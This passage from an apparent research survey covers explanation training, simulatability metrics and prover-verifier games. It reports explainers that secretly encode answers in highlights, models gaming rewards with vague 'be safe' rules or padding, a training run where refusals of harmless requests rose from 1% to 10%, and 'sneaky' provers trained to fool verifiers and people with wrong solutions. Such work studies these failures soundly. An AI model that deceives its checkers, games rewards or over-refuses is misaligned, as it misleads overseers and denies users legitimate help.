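In Pruthi and colleagues' test, the recipient does not see the explanation while deciding, as a tenant would. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the recipient see the explanation during the test, then tried to correct for leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the answer. They could not simply discard the explanations that leaked, because they estimated that about 85% and 97% of the explanations in two human-written collections did so. Some of these explanations were also reasonable. For example, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" is a reasonable explanation for choosing "exhaustion", even though it gives away that choice.

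Their recipient is a language model, the *simulator*, which tries to predict the explained model's output $\hat y$ three times for each item. It sees the question $x$ alone, then the explanation $\hat e$ alone, and then both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. The gain from the explanation on one item is

$$\mathbb{1}[\hat y\mid x,\hat e]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y\mid x],$$

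where each term is 1 if the simulator predicts correctly from the information after the bar. Hase and colleagues average this gain separately over the non-leaking items ($\text{LAS}_0$) and the leaking items ($\text{LAS}_1$), and then give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right).$$

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Items | Number | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
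|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +40 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 95 | +35 points |

The unadjusted gain is 35 points, and almost all of it comes from explanations that reveal the answer. The adjusted score is $(40-10)/2$, or 15 points.

The adjustment reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it, because the gain on leaking items still counts for half the score. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and that it can be high if all but one do. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations restate the answer, for a gain of 40 points, and the other happens to turn a wrong prediction into a right one. The adjusted score is then $(100+40)/2$, or 70 points.

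Hase and colleagues also used the idea to train the explaining model together with a simulator, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that merely restated the output. This raised the adjusted score in some settings. Their target improved on the usual practice of comparing a model's explanations with ones that people had written, because that comparison favours an explanation of the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one.

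### Training the explainer through the student

Explainers trained with a recipient that can see the explanation have learned to encode the answer in the explanation. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) report that an earlier system sometimes signaled the answer by highlighting only punctuation or common words such as "the". They therefore trained their explainer on a test in which the recipient doesn't see explanations.

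Their method solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a student with weights $\theta$ to match the teacher's outputs and, with importance $\beta$, its explanations:

$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x),T(x))+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x),E_\phi(x))\big].$$

$S_\theta$ is the student, $T$ the teacher, $E_\phi$ the explainer and $E_S$ the student's own highlighting. The outer problem chooses the explainer's weights $\phi$ so that the resulting student predicts the teacher well on other items, without explanations:

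$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),T(x))\big].$$

Training a new student after every change to the explainer would take too much computation. Fernandes and colleagues instead let the student take a single training step, calculate how a small change to the explainer would have altered the student's error after that step, and adjust the explainer to reduce that error. This calculation works because highlights are numbers that can change gradually. Methods for training explanations in words use reinforcement learning or select good examples, because words can't change gradually.

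All three teachers were transformers, a type of network with many separate attention components, and the explainer learned only how much weight to give each component when combining them into highlights. On film reviews, a student with 500 examples agreed with the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five standard methods and 91.5% with the learned explainer. With 2,000 examples, the learned explainer's lead over the best standard method shrank to about one point (92.8% against 91.5%).

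The gains were smaller on images. With 2,250 pictures, agreement rose from 81.2% without explanations to 83.1% with learned ones, while the best standard method reached 82.5%. When the task was rating translation quality, the learned explainer raised the correlation between the student's and teacher's ratings from 0.77 to 0.86 with 4,200 examples, but a standard method did slightly better with 8,400. The method seems most useful when the student has few training examples.

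The learned highlights also overlapped more with the words people had marked in film reviews than the standard methods' highlights did, and three volunteers ranked them first for images. Because training used no human judgements, these results are some evidence that the explainer was not relying on a code that only the student model could interpret, though the image ranking is weak evidence because it came from only three people.

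### Predicting answers to altered questions

Newer work explains models in words and uses a ready-made language model as the recipient. This recipient doesn't need training, but it sees the explanation during the test. To stop it from repeating the answer, researchers ask it to predict how the explained model would answer a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*.

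Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test into a training method. The explanation is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the main version, the model answers a multiple-choice question with and without an inserted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A simulator reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer to it, then predicts what the model answered without the cue. The simulator also makes a baseline prediction without seeing the reasoning.

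If the simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning becomes a positive training example. If not, it becomes a negative one, and the model tries up to ten times to rewrite it to get a correct prediction. Training makes positive examples more likely and negative ones less likely. Each example's weight depends on whether the reasoning corrected a wrong baseline prediction or made a right one wrong.

Cues change the model's answer in only a minority of cases, so a simulator that always predicted no change would be right most of the time. Hase and Potts therefore measure both the share of changed answers that the simulator detects and the share of unchanged answers that it correctly identifies, and use the square root of the product of the two as the score. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points after training on four sets of questions about logic, ethics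 and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the changed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

In one question, about whether a woman had done wrong by eating a doughnut her husband was saving, the cue was the user's opinion that she had not. Before training, the model argued that she hadn't and answered "no". After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer "yes", but that it would defer to the user, and it answered "no". Its explanation became more honest, but its answer didn't change. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward doesn't favor relying on any particular evidence. The questions also had only two options, so when a model's explanation states that a cue changed its answer, the simulator can infer the original answer.

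The results were much weaker when another language model wrote the altered questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. Prediction improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on one kind of alteration did not help with the other. The method also worked less well on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose only from 53% to 57% on those cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an option.

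Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning on the same reward. It also worked better on unfamiliar cues, scoring 81% compared with about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it almost unchanged. The model's accuracy on its tasks usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) introduces OPeX, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to explain other models' behaviour on text and structured data. Group-relative training rewards OPeX for recoverability and simulatability. Recoverability measures whether an explanation lets a recipient reproduce the explained model's outputs on examples the explainer has seen, and simulatability measures the same for new examples. OPeX scored about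 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, higher than much larger models and explanations written by people.

The simulatability score is more informative than the recoverability score, because an explanation could get perfect recoverability by listing the examples and their outputs. In user studies, OPeX's explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent baselines. Malladi and Srivastava describe this as helping people anticipate the model's predictions. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that the training carries over to human readers, but it is not evidence that those readers would make better decisions.

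### Rewarding a model for describing itself accurately

A model can also explain its general behaviour instead of a single answer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe how it handles a type of request, separately record how it responds to such a request, and reward agreement between the two. They can update the description, the behaviour, or both to make them agree.

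Their simplest test used 100 imaginary coins with different biases. They trained a language model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the biases of only 50. For 40 of the others, they rewarded it for stating a bias that made its own flips likely. If the model produces $h$ heads and $t$ tails and states a probability of heads $b$, the reward is

$$h\log b+t\log(1-b).$$

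This is the logarithmic score again. For seven heads and three tails it is highest at $b=0.7$, where it equals −6.1. A stated bias of 0.5 scores −6.9, and 0.9 scores −7.6.

Pres and colleagues kept the last ten coins out of this training. On those coins, the match between stated biases and the model's own flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. Training on the model's own behaviour therefore worked about as well as training on the true biases, at least in a task where the behaviour already followed those biases closely.

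The other test was about which requests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would refuse. Llama wrote a short rule for each category of request, and several AI judges with different ethical outlooks scored whether its responses followed the rule. After training Llama on descriptions, Pres and colleagues gave the rules to another model, Gemini, which wrote requests that the rules implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 92% of them, compared with 36% before training, and still complied with 99% of the requests it was supposed to accept.

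Gemini also predicted Llama's responses to a separate set of borderline requests, with and without the rules. Before training, the rules made its predictions slightly worse. After training, they removed 81% of its errors. For example, if Gemini had been right half the time without the rules, it would have been right about 90% of the time with them.

Training the behaviour instead made the model safer but no easier to predict. The success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful responses fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Gemini's predictions were now worse with the rules than without them. The judges scored agreement higher than before, but the rules were still too vague to show which requests the model would refuse.

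The main way a model can cheat this reward is by stating vague rules. In early attempts, the model often drifted towards claiming that its principle was to "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost anything it might do. Pres and colleagues chose judges with conflicting outlooks so that they would disagree about vague rules, and required each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. Even with these measures, the training data must include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one.

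### Do the two kinds of test agree?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared testing with the explanation present and testing after removing it. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages and explained their answers. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. Following Pruthi and colleagues, Hong and Roth also trained small student models on the models' answers, with and without explanations, and tested them on new questions without explanations.

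They tested the models' own reasoning as well as *template attributions*, fixed sentences that quote the part of the passage that most influenced the answer. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for two of the three models:

| Explanation | Judge, predicting Llama | Judge, predicting Mistral | Student of Llama | Student of Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +15.3 | +3.3 |
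| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Template quoting the top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Template naming the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Reasoning written before the answer does well on both tests, though it helps Mistral's student only slightly. Quoted sentences helped the judge a great deal but didn't help the students at all. Hong and Roth also report rank correlations between the two tests, which are strongly positive for reasoning and weak or negative for templates. Each correlation is based on only six values, from three models and two closely related measures, so the gains themselves are better evidence.

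Hong and Roth attribute the disagreement to the difference between using an explanation immediately and learning from it, but their prompts may offer a simpler cause. The judge's prompt contains both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, which the students do receive. A quoted sentence therefore adds information about the text only for the judge. If so, much of the 16.9-point gain comes from seeing part of the passage. The gain also depends on the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, quoted sentences improved predictions of Llama's answers by only 3.9 points, while reasoning still improved them by 17.9.

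Even the gain from reasoning depended little on which model wrote it. When the judge predicted Qwen's answers, Qwen's own reasoning added 22.3 points and Mistral's added 21.8. The judge mainly learned from the reasoning what the passage contained, which helps predict any model that reads the passage competently.

### Agreeing with a model that is wrong

A student can learn to predict a wrong model perfectly without learning anything true about the world. Suppose a teacher answers 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Without explanations, a student matches 80 of the teacher's right answers and 5 of its wrong ones, so they agree 85% of the time. The student's accuracy is also 85%, because it correctly gives the opposite answer on the other five questions the teacher gets wrong. With explanations, the student matches 85 of the right answers and all 10 wrong ones. Agreement rises to 95%, but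 accuracy stays at 85% because the student has gained five right answers and copied five more of the teacher's mistakes. A reward for simulatability would therefore rise by ten points, while a reward for decision accuracy would not change.

This matters less to an auditor who wants to know when a model will refuse a request or defer to a user, because the auditor is trying to learn the model's behaviour itself.

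## Student models that use an explanation to solve a problem

A student model scored against the correct answer gets no credit for copying another model's mistakes. Most of this work uses mathematics, puzzles and code, where a program can check the answer. In some designs the student reads the explanation while it answers. In others it trains on many explanations and then solves new problems without any.

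### An explainer that already has the solution

Developers often improve a small model through *distillation*, training it to reproduce a large model's written reasoning. The large model was usually rewarded for solving problems, which doesn't guarantee that other models can learn much from what it writes. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained an explainer to teach. It receives both the question and a worked solution, and only has to write the reasoning that connects them. This avoids a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns nothing from questions it never solves because it earns no reward for them.

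To score an explanation $t$ of a question $q$, Cetin and colleagues give both to a fixed student model $\pi_s$ and calculate how probable the student finds each token of the solution $s$:

$$r^{\text{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}+\alpha\min\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}.$$

This score can rank explanations even when the student would fail with all of them. The average log-probability covers the whole solution but can hide one decisive step that the student still doesn't expect. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the student gives 99 of them a log-probability of −0.05 and the crucial one −8. The average is −0.13, the same as for a solution in which every token scores −0.13 and the student follows all of it. Adding the minimum log-probability, weighted by $\alpha = 0.01$ as in the experiments, lowers the first score to −0.21 and leaves the second at about −0.13. The minimum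 alone would be a poor reward because it depends only on the worst token.

### Penalising steps the student would not expect

An explainer that has the solution can simply copy it, which is an easy form of answer leakage. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for text that the student would find implausible from the question alone:

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_s)\}+\alpha\max\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_s)\},\qquad r=r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda r^{\text{KL}}.$$

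At each token of the explanation, the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the explainer's and the student's predictions of the next token. The explainer $\pi_\theta$ is given the solution, while the student is given only the question and the explanation so far. The divergence is large where the explainer assigns high probability to a token to which the student assigns low probability.

Here is an invented example for the question "What is 17 × 24?", with $\lambda$ at 3 as in the experiments and the small $\alpha$ terms left out:

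| Explanation | Score for the solution | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so add them." | −0.10 | 3 × 0.05 | −0.25 |
| "408" | −0.01 | 3 × 3.8 | −11.41 |

Without the penalty, "408" would score highest, because a student that has just read the answer gives it a probability close to 1. The divergence is 3.8 if the explainer gives "408" a 90% probability as the opening token and the student gives it 1%.

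When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, the explainer learned to repeat the solution. Student models trained on its output averaged 34.1% on three tests, down from 39.2% before this training. Those trained on explanations from an explainer trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%.

The maximum inside the penalty discourages padding an explanation with easy sentences until one implausible leap hardly affects the average. When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum terms together, the explanations became repetitive and grew to nearly twice the length of the larger model's reasoning, and the students' average fell to 47.4%.

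The penalty has a drawback, because the student model also rates unfamiliar facts as implausible. An explanation that quotes an unusual clause from a lease would lose points for the sentence the tenant needs, while a fluent but false argument for the right answer might lose very few.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the student's dependence on an explanation instead of the implausibility of its wording. They train one model to write hints for problems on which another model, the student, has failed every attempt. Hints that leak the answer or a key intermediate result get a fixed penalty. For the rest, they take each correct attempt $\tau$ that the student makes with the hint $h$ and measure how much the hint raised its probability:

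$$\rho=\log\pi(\tau\mid q,h)-\log\pi(\tau\mid q).$$

A hint that suggests factoring the left-hand side keeps this *hint reliance* low, while one that writes out the factors makes it high and lowers the reward. Xia and colleagues prove that if the student succeeds with probability $p_h$ with the hint, and its average reliance over correct attempts is $\rho_c$, then its probability of success without the hint is at least $p_h e^{-\rho_c}$. For example, if the student succeeds half the time with a hint and its average reliance is 1.6, its chance of success without one is at least 10%.

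This bound describes the student before it has learned anything from the hint. A hint that raises the student's chance of success from 1% to 50% must have a reliance of at least 3.9, so the reward penalizes the hints that help most on problems the student almost never solves. During training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their reward. They still report that their method gives better results than standard training and earlier kinds of hint when students are tested without hints.

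### Results against a much larger teacher

Cetin and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter explainer with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Both wrote reasoning for the same questions, and another model had tidied up R1's. The table gives students' average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), where they had no explanations to read:

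| Student, number of training examples | Before training | Trained on R1's reasoning | Trained on the small explainer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The advantage is clearer with 1,000 examples than with 17,000. AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, and each student answered each problem once, so one problem changes the average by 1.1 points. In the last row, the small explainer's lead is one AIME problem, two of the 500 MATH problems and three of the 198 science questions. On a separate set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with the small explainer's reasoning than with R1's (34.6% against 36.1%).

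The small explainer also depended on R1. Cetin and colleagues first trained it on examples of R1's reasoning to teach it the format, and the student model that supplied the reward had trained on such examples too. Before any reinforcement learning, they had this explainer write 16 explanations of every problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' results correlated with rank (above 0.89), and the student trained on the top-ranked set achieved 90% of the gain from R1's reasoning. This is the best evidence that the reward identifies useful explanations, because the same model wrote all 16 sets about the same problems.

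### Weaker explainers and stronger students

An explainer that is worse at the task than its student can't simply hand over good answers. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write instructions for a 7-billion-parameter one on mathematics questions. The reward for the instructions on question $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(m_{ik})-s_i,$$

where $g(m_{ik})$ is the score of the student's $k$-th answer and $s_i$ is its average score over ten attempts without instructions. They used ten answers per question. If the student is right half the time, this reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.5 for a single answer to about 0.16. The baseline makes the reward easier to interpret but cancels out in group-relative training.

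Ge and colleagues report improvements of 98% on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but don't say what they measured the percentages against. A relative gain of 98% is possible only if accuracy started at 50.5% or below. They also report a 134% improvement on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, but reward models produced those scores, so this is closer to an approval reward. They describe no check for leakage and don't say which questions they kept out of training. Their more useful result is that instructions from the untrained small models did not help, and instructions from GPT-4o slightly lowered performance on two of the three tests, so being good at a task doesn't make a model good at advising on it.

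*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a tax task in which GPT-4.1 mini calculates what a person owes, reads advice from a small model and then revises its answer. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. A second attempt can't explain the gain, because GPT-4.1 mini also got one with the untrained advisor and its accuracy fell. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never trained with that model. The test had only 25 tax profiles, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

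Unlike Ge and colleagues, they found no significant gain on MATH-500 with GPT-4o mini as the student. They suggest that the advisor could add nothing because the student already had the mathematical knowledge.

More recently, *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write one prompt for a whole task. The writer reads ten of a student model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt that addresses the mistakes. The prompt can't reveal the answers to the test questions, because the writer never sees them. On a collection of puzzles, the trained writer's prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 points over a plain prompt, compared with 5.5 points before training. Accuracy reached 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which longer reasoning helps, and ran the student at low reasoning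 effort, so a prompt that mostly makes the student think for longer could earn much of this reward.

### Choosing when to explain

An explainer that is sometimes wrong can do harm by explaining everything. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) limited how many questions an explainer model could explain to a student model. They trained neither model, and both were small by current standards. The explainer saw a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. For each new question, it then estimated how much an explanation would raise the student's confidence in the correct answer, and it explained the questions with the largest expected gain.

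On questions that require combining several facts, the student was right 58% of the time with its own reasoning and 63% when the explainer explained every question. Accuracy reached 71% when the explainer explained only the 40% of questions it estimated were most promising. But it made those estimates using the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in deployment. When it used its own answers instead and chose 20% of the questions, accuracy was at most 2 points higher than with the alternatives, or up to 5 points higher with a much stronger explainer.

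Saha and colleagues also guarded against leakage. In school mathematics, the full explanation ends in the answer, so the student saw only the first step.

### Content, format or extra computation

These experiments show that trained explanations can make models more accurate on related benchmarks, but not that people would benefit. Cetin and colleagues' explanations are long monologues full of restarts and repeated checks, and their penalty uses a 7-billion-parameter model to measure plausibility. Even *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a tutor on the gains of simulated students, asked people which tutor they preferred but did not test whether they learned.

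The models' gains may also come from the structure and presentation of the explanations rather than their content. Cetin and colleagues cite a distillation study in which Li and colleagues argue that the structure of reasoning may matter more than its correctness. A comparison by Cetin and colleagues also suggests that presentation matters a great deal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems in the ordinary way and used its reasoning to prepare students for further reinforcement learning. The students averaged 38.6% with the raw reasoning and 43.9% when GPT-4.1 mini had improved its format and structure. That 5.3-point difference is larger than the trained explainer's 2.9-point lead over R1 with 17,000 examples and the smaller student, although the editing may have improved the content too.

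Length is another possible cause, since the trained explanations were 39% longer than R1's. But it can't be the only cause, because removing the minimum and maximum terms led to padded explanations that were even longer and produced worse students.

Separating these causes requires comparisons in which only one thing changes. Here is an invented example for a student that reads the explanation while answering:

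| What the student gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 50% |
| The question and an equal amount of extra reasoning of its own | 55% |
| An untrained explainer's explanation, in the same format and length | 60% |
| The trained explainer's explanation | 66% |
| The trained explainer's explanation with its decisive steps made wrong | 54% |
| The trained explainer's explanation with any statement of the answer removed | 64% |

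Of the 16-point gain, 5 points could come from computation alone, and training the explainer adds 6. Putting errors in the decisive steps while keeping the layout lowers accuracy by 12 points, so the student is using the content. Removing the answer lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so little of the gain comes from the explanation giving away the answer.

A student that trains on explanations needs to be compared with one that trains on the same questions and solutions without them. Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison by putting solved examples in the student's prompt and testing it on new questions. Accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6% with the explainer's explanations and to 59% with the answers alone, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. Developers should also match the amount of training text and have one model rewrite all the explanations in the same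 layout.

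## Training solutions that weaker verifiers can check

A recipient who can't solve a problem may still be able to tell whether someone else's solution is right. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking proposed factors takes only multiplication. A *verifier* is a model or person, usually weaker than the solver, that judges whether a solution is correct. *Legibility* is how easily a verifier can follow and check a solution. Developers can train a strong model to write solutions that a weak verifier can judge accurately, but the strong model may learn to fool the verifier instead, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to mislead their readers.

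### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a verifier network against a more powerful *prover* network that can try to fool it. The two play a game over yes/no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth is. Their rewards coincide when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

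In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. Training produced a protocol in which the prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks for a plus at that spot. If the picture contains no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

Anil and colleagues define success with two properties from the theory of computation. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it when the true answer is "yes", and *sound* if no prover can when the true answer is "no". A tenant who believes every "yes" is complete but not sound, and one who believes nothing is sound but not complete. A tenant who insists on seeing the clause that permits dogs and checks it against the lease can be both.

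The order in which the two networks commit to their strategies matters because, if the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts to it, the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this the "flood-the-zone" failure. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half the true answers are "yes" and the prover's messages contain no information, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% each time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages lead the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 90% when the answer is "yes" and 10% when it is "no", the prover's average loss rises to $(0.11+2.30)/2$, or about 1.20.

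If the verifier must choose its strategy first, before it sees the question, its best choice is one that rewards valid proofs and can't be fooled. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium here, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on, has both properties, which are called completeness and soundness. In their experiments, verifiers trained with purely cooperative provers were easy to deceive, but a verifier trained in the game resisted deception even when the researchers froze it and optimised messages directly to convince it.

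*Neural Interactive Proofs* extends this framework to several provers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), the verifier is a fixed, hand-written program. An ordinary model trained to find greatest common divisors got almost every answer right but couldn't prove them to that program. A model trained on transcripts of proofs proved 60.3% of its answers, and one trained on annotated transcripts proved 96.7%. Few subjects have a hand-written check as reliable as the one for divisors, so most verifiers have to learn to judge solutions.

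### Helpful and sneaky provers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model solely for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

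In their version of the game, the verifier reads a complete solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. A single prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the *sneaky* prover for incorrect ones that it finds convincing. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had used about 1,000 times as much computation in its initial training as the verifier. Each round has three steps:

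1. Train a new verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, written by the original model and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. Return the prover to its original weights and train it in both roles against this verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the data for the next verifier.

A trick that fools one verifier therefore becomes a training example for the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round has correct arithmetic but multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes the father 75.

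Language models can't meet the strict definitions of completeness and soundness, so Kirchner and colleagues relax them. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should usually accept its correct solutions. The verifier should rarely accept wrong solutions that a prover of the same kind finds with limited training.

The prover's reward can't simply be the accuracy of the verifier's decision. In the lease example, the AI's answer is fixed before the explainer writes, so a reward for getting the tenant to reject a wrong answer makes sense. Here the prover chooses the answer too. If it earned a point for every correct verdict, it could write obviously wrong solutions and collect a point each time the verifier rejected one. Kirchner and colleagues instead reward the helpful prover only for correct solutions. The most effective of their three rewards compares the verifier's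 score for each solution with the average for that problem. The table applies it to four invented solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A solution that scores below average gets −1 even if it is correct, so this reward prioritizes being convincing. Another version prioritized correctness and worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that version the two roles quickly developed different styles, which would let a verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could easily distinguish the two roles throughout training with that version. With the first reward, it could distinguish them in the early rounds but was close to chance by the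 last.

The third version dropped the roles and used only the verifier's score as the reward, which amounts to an approval reward with a judge that improves each round. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly in a pilot study.

The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier matters as well. Training was unstable and produced repetitive nonsense when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

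### How well people could check the solutions

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw only one solution at a time, unlike the judge in a debate between two models. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people whose results were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Half the solutions each person saw were correct, so their accuracy gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

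Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The game therefore improved the model while leaving its solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start.

People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions was fairly high at first and fell over the rounds. This suggests that tricks that fool a small model also fool people, but the evidence is weak. It comes from the pilot study, in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results, and fatigue alone could have caused the decline.

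The main test also left out about a third of the problems in each round, those for which the prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so it gives little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems. One experiment on school mathematics can't show whether training against small models generally helps human readers.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. OpenAI says the game produced half the improvement that training only for correctness did, which would put the original model's accuracy at about 40%.

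Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the tax may be higher than necessary because they used the same text as both the model's working and its proof. Solving a problem may require trying several approaches, but a reader only needs the one that worked. The researchers propose training a second model to turn the working into a proof.

Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a *decoupled* game. They train a *solver* only for correctness and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, and must keep their answers. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution with a different one. Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier again commits first, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

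They tested it on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the 0.1-point difference in accuracy amounts to a single problem. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a translator that doesn't change answers can't lower accuracy. Showing that the translations are easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee have little evidence of that. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, and in the second round the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

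The solver and translators were Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion, all small and already old in 2026. The comparison with the ordinary game probably also exaggerates the tax, because the ordinary game's prover had to write a proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of that prover's low accuracy.

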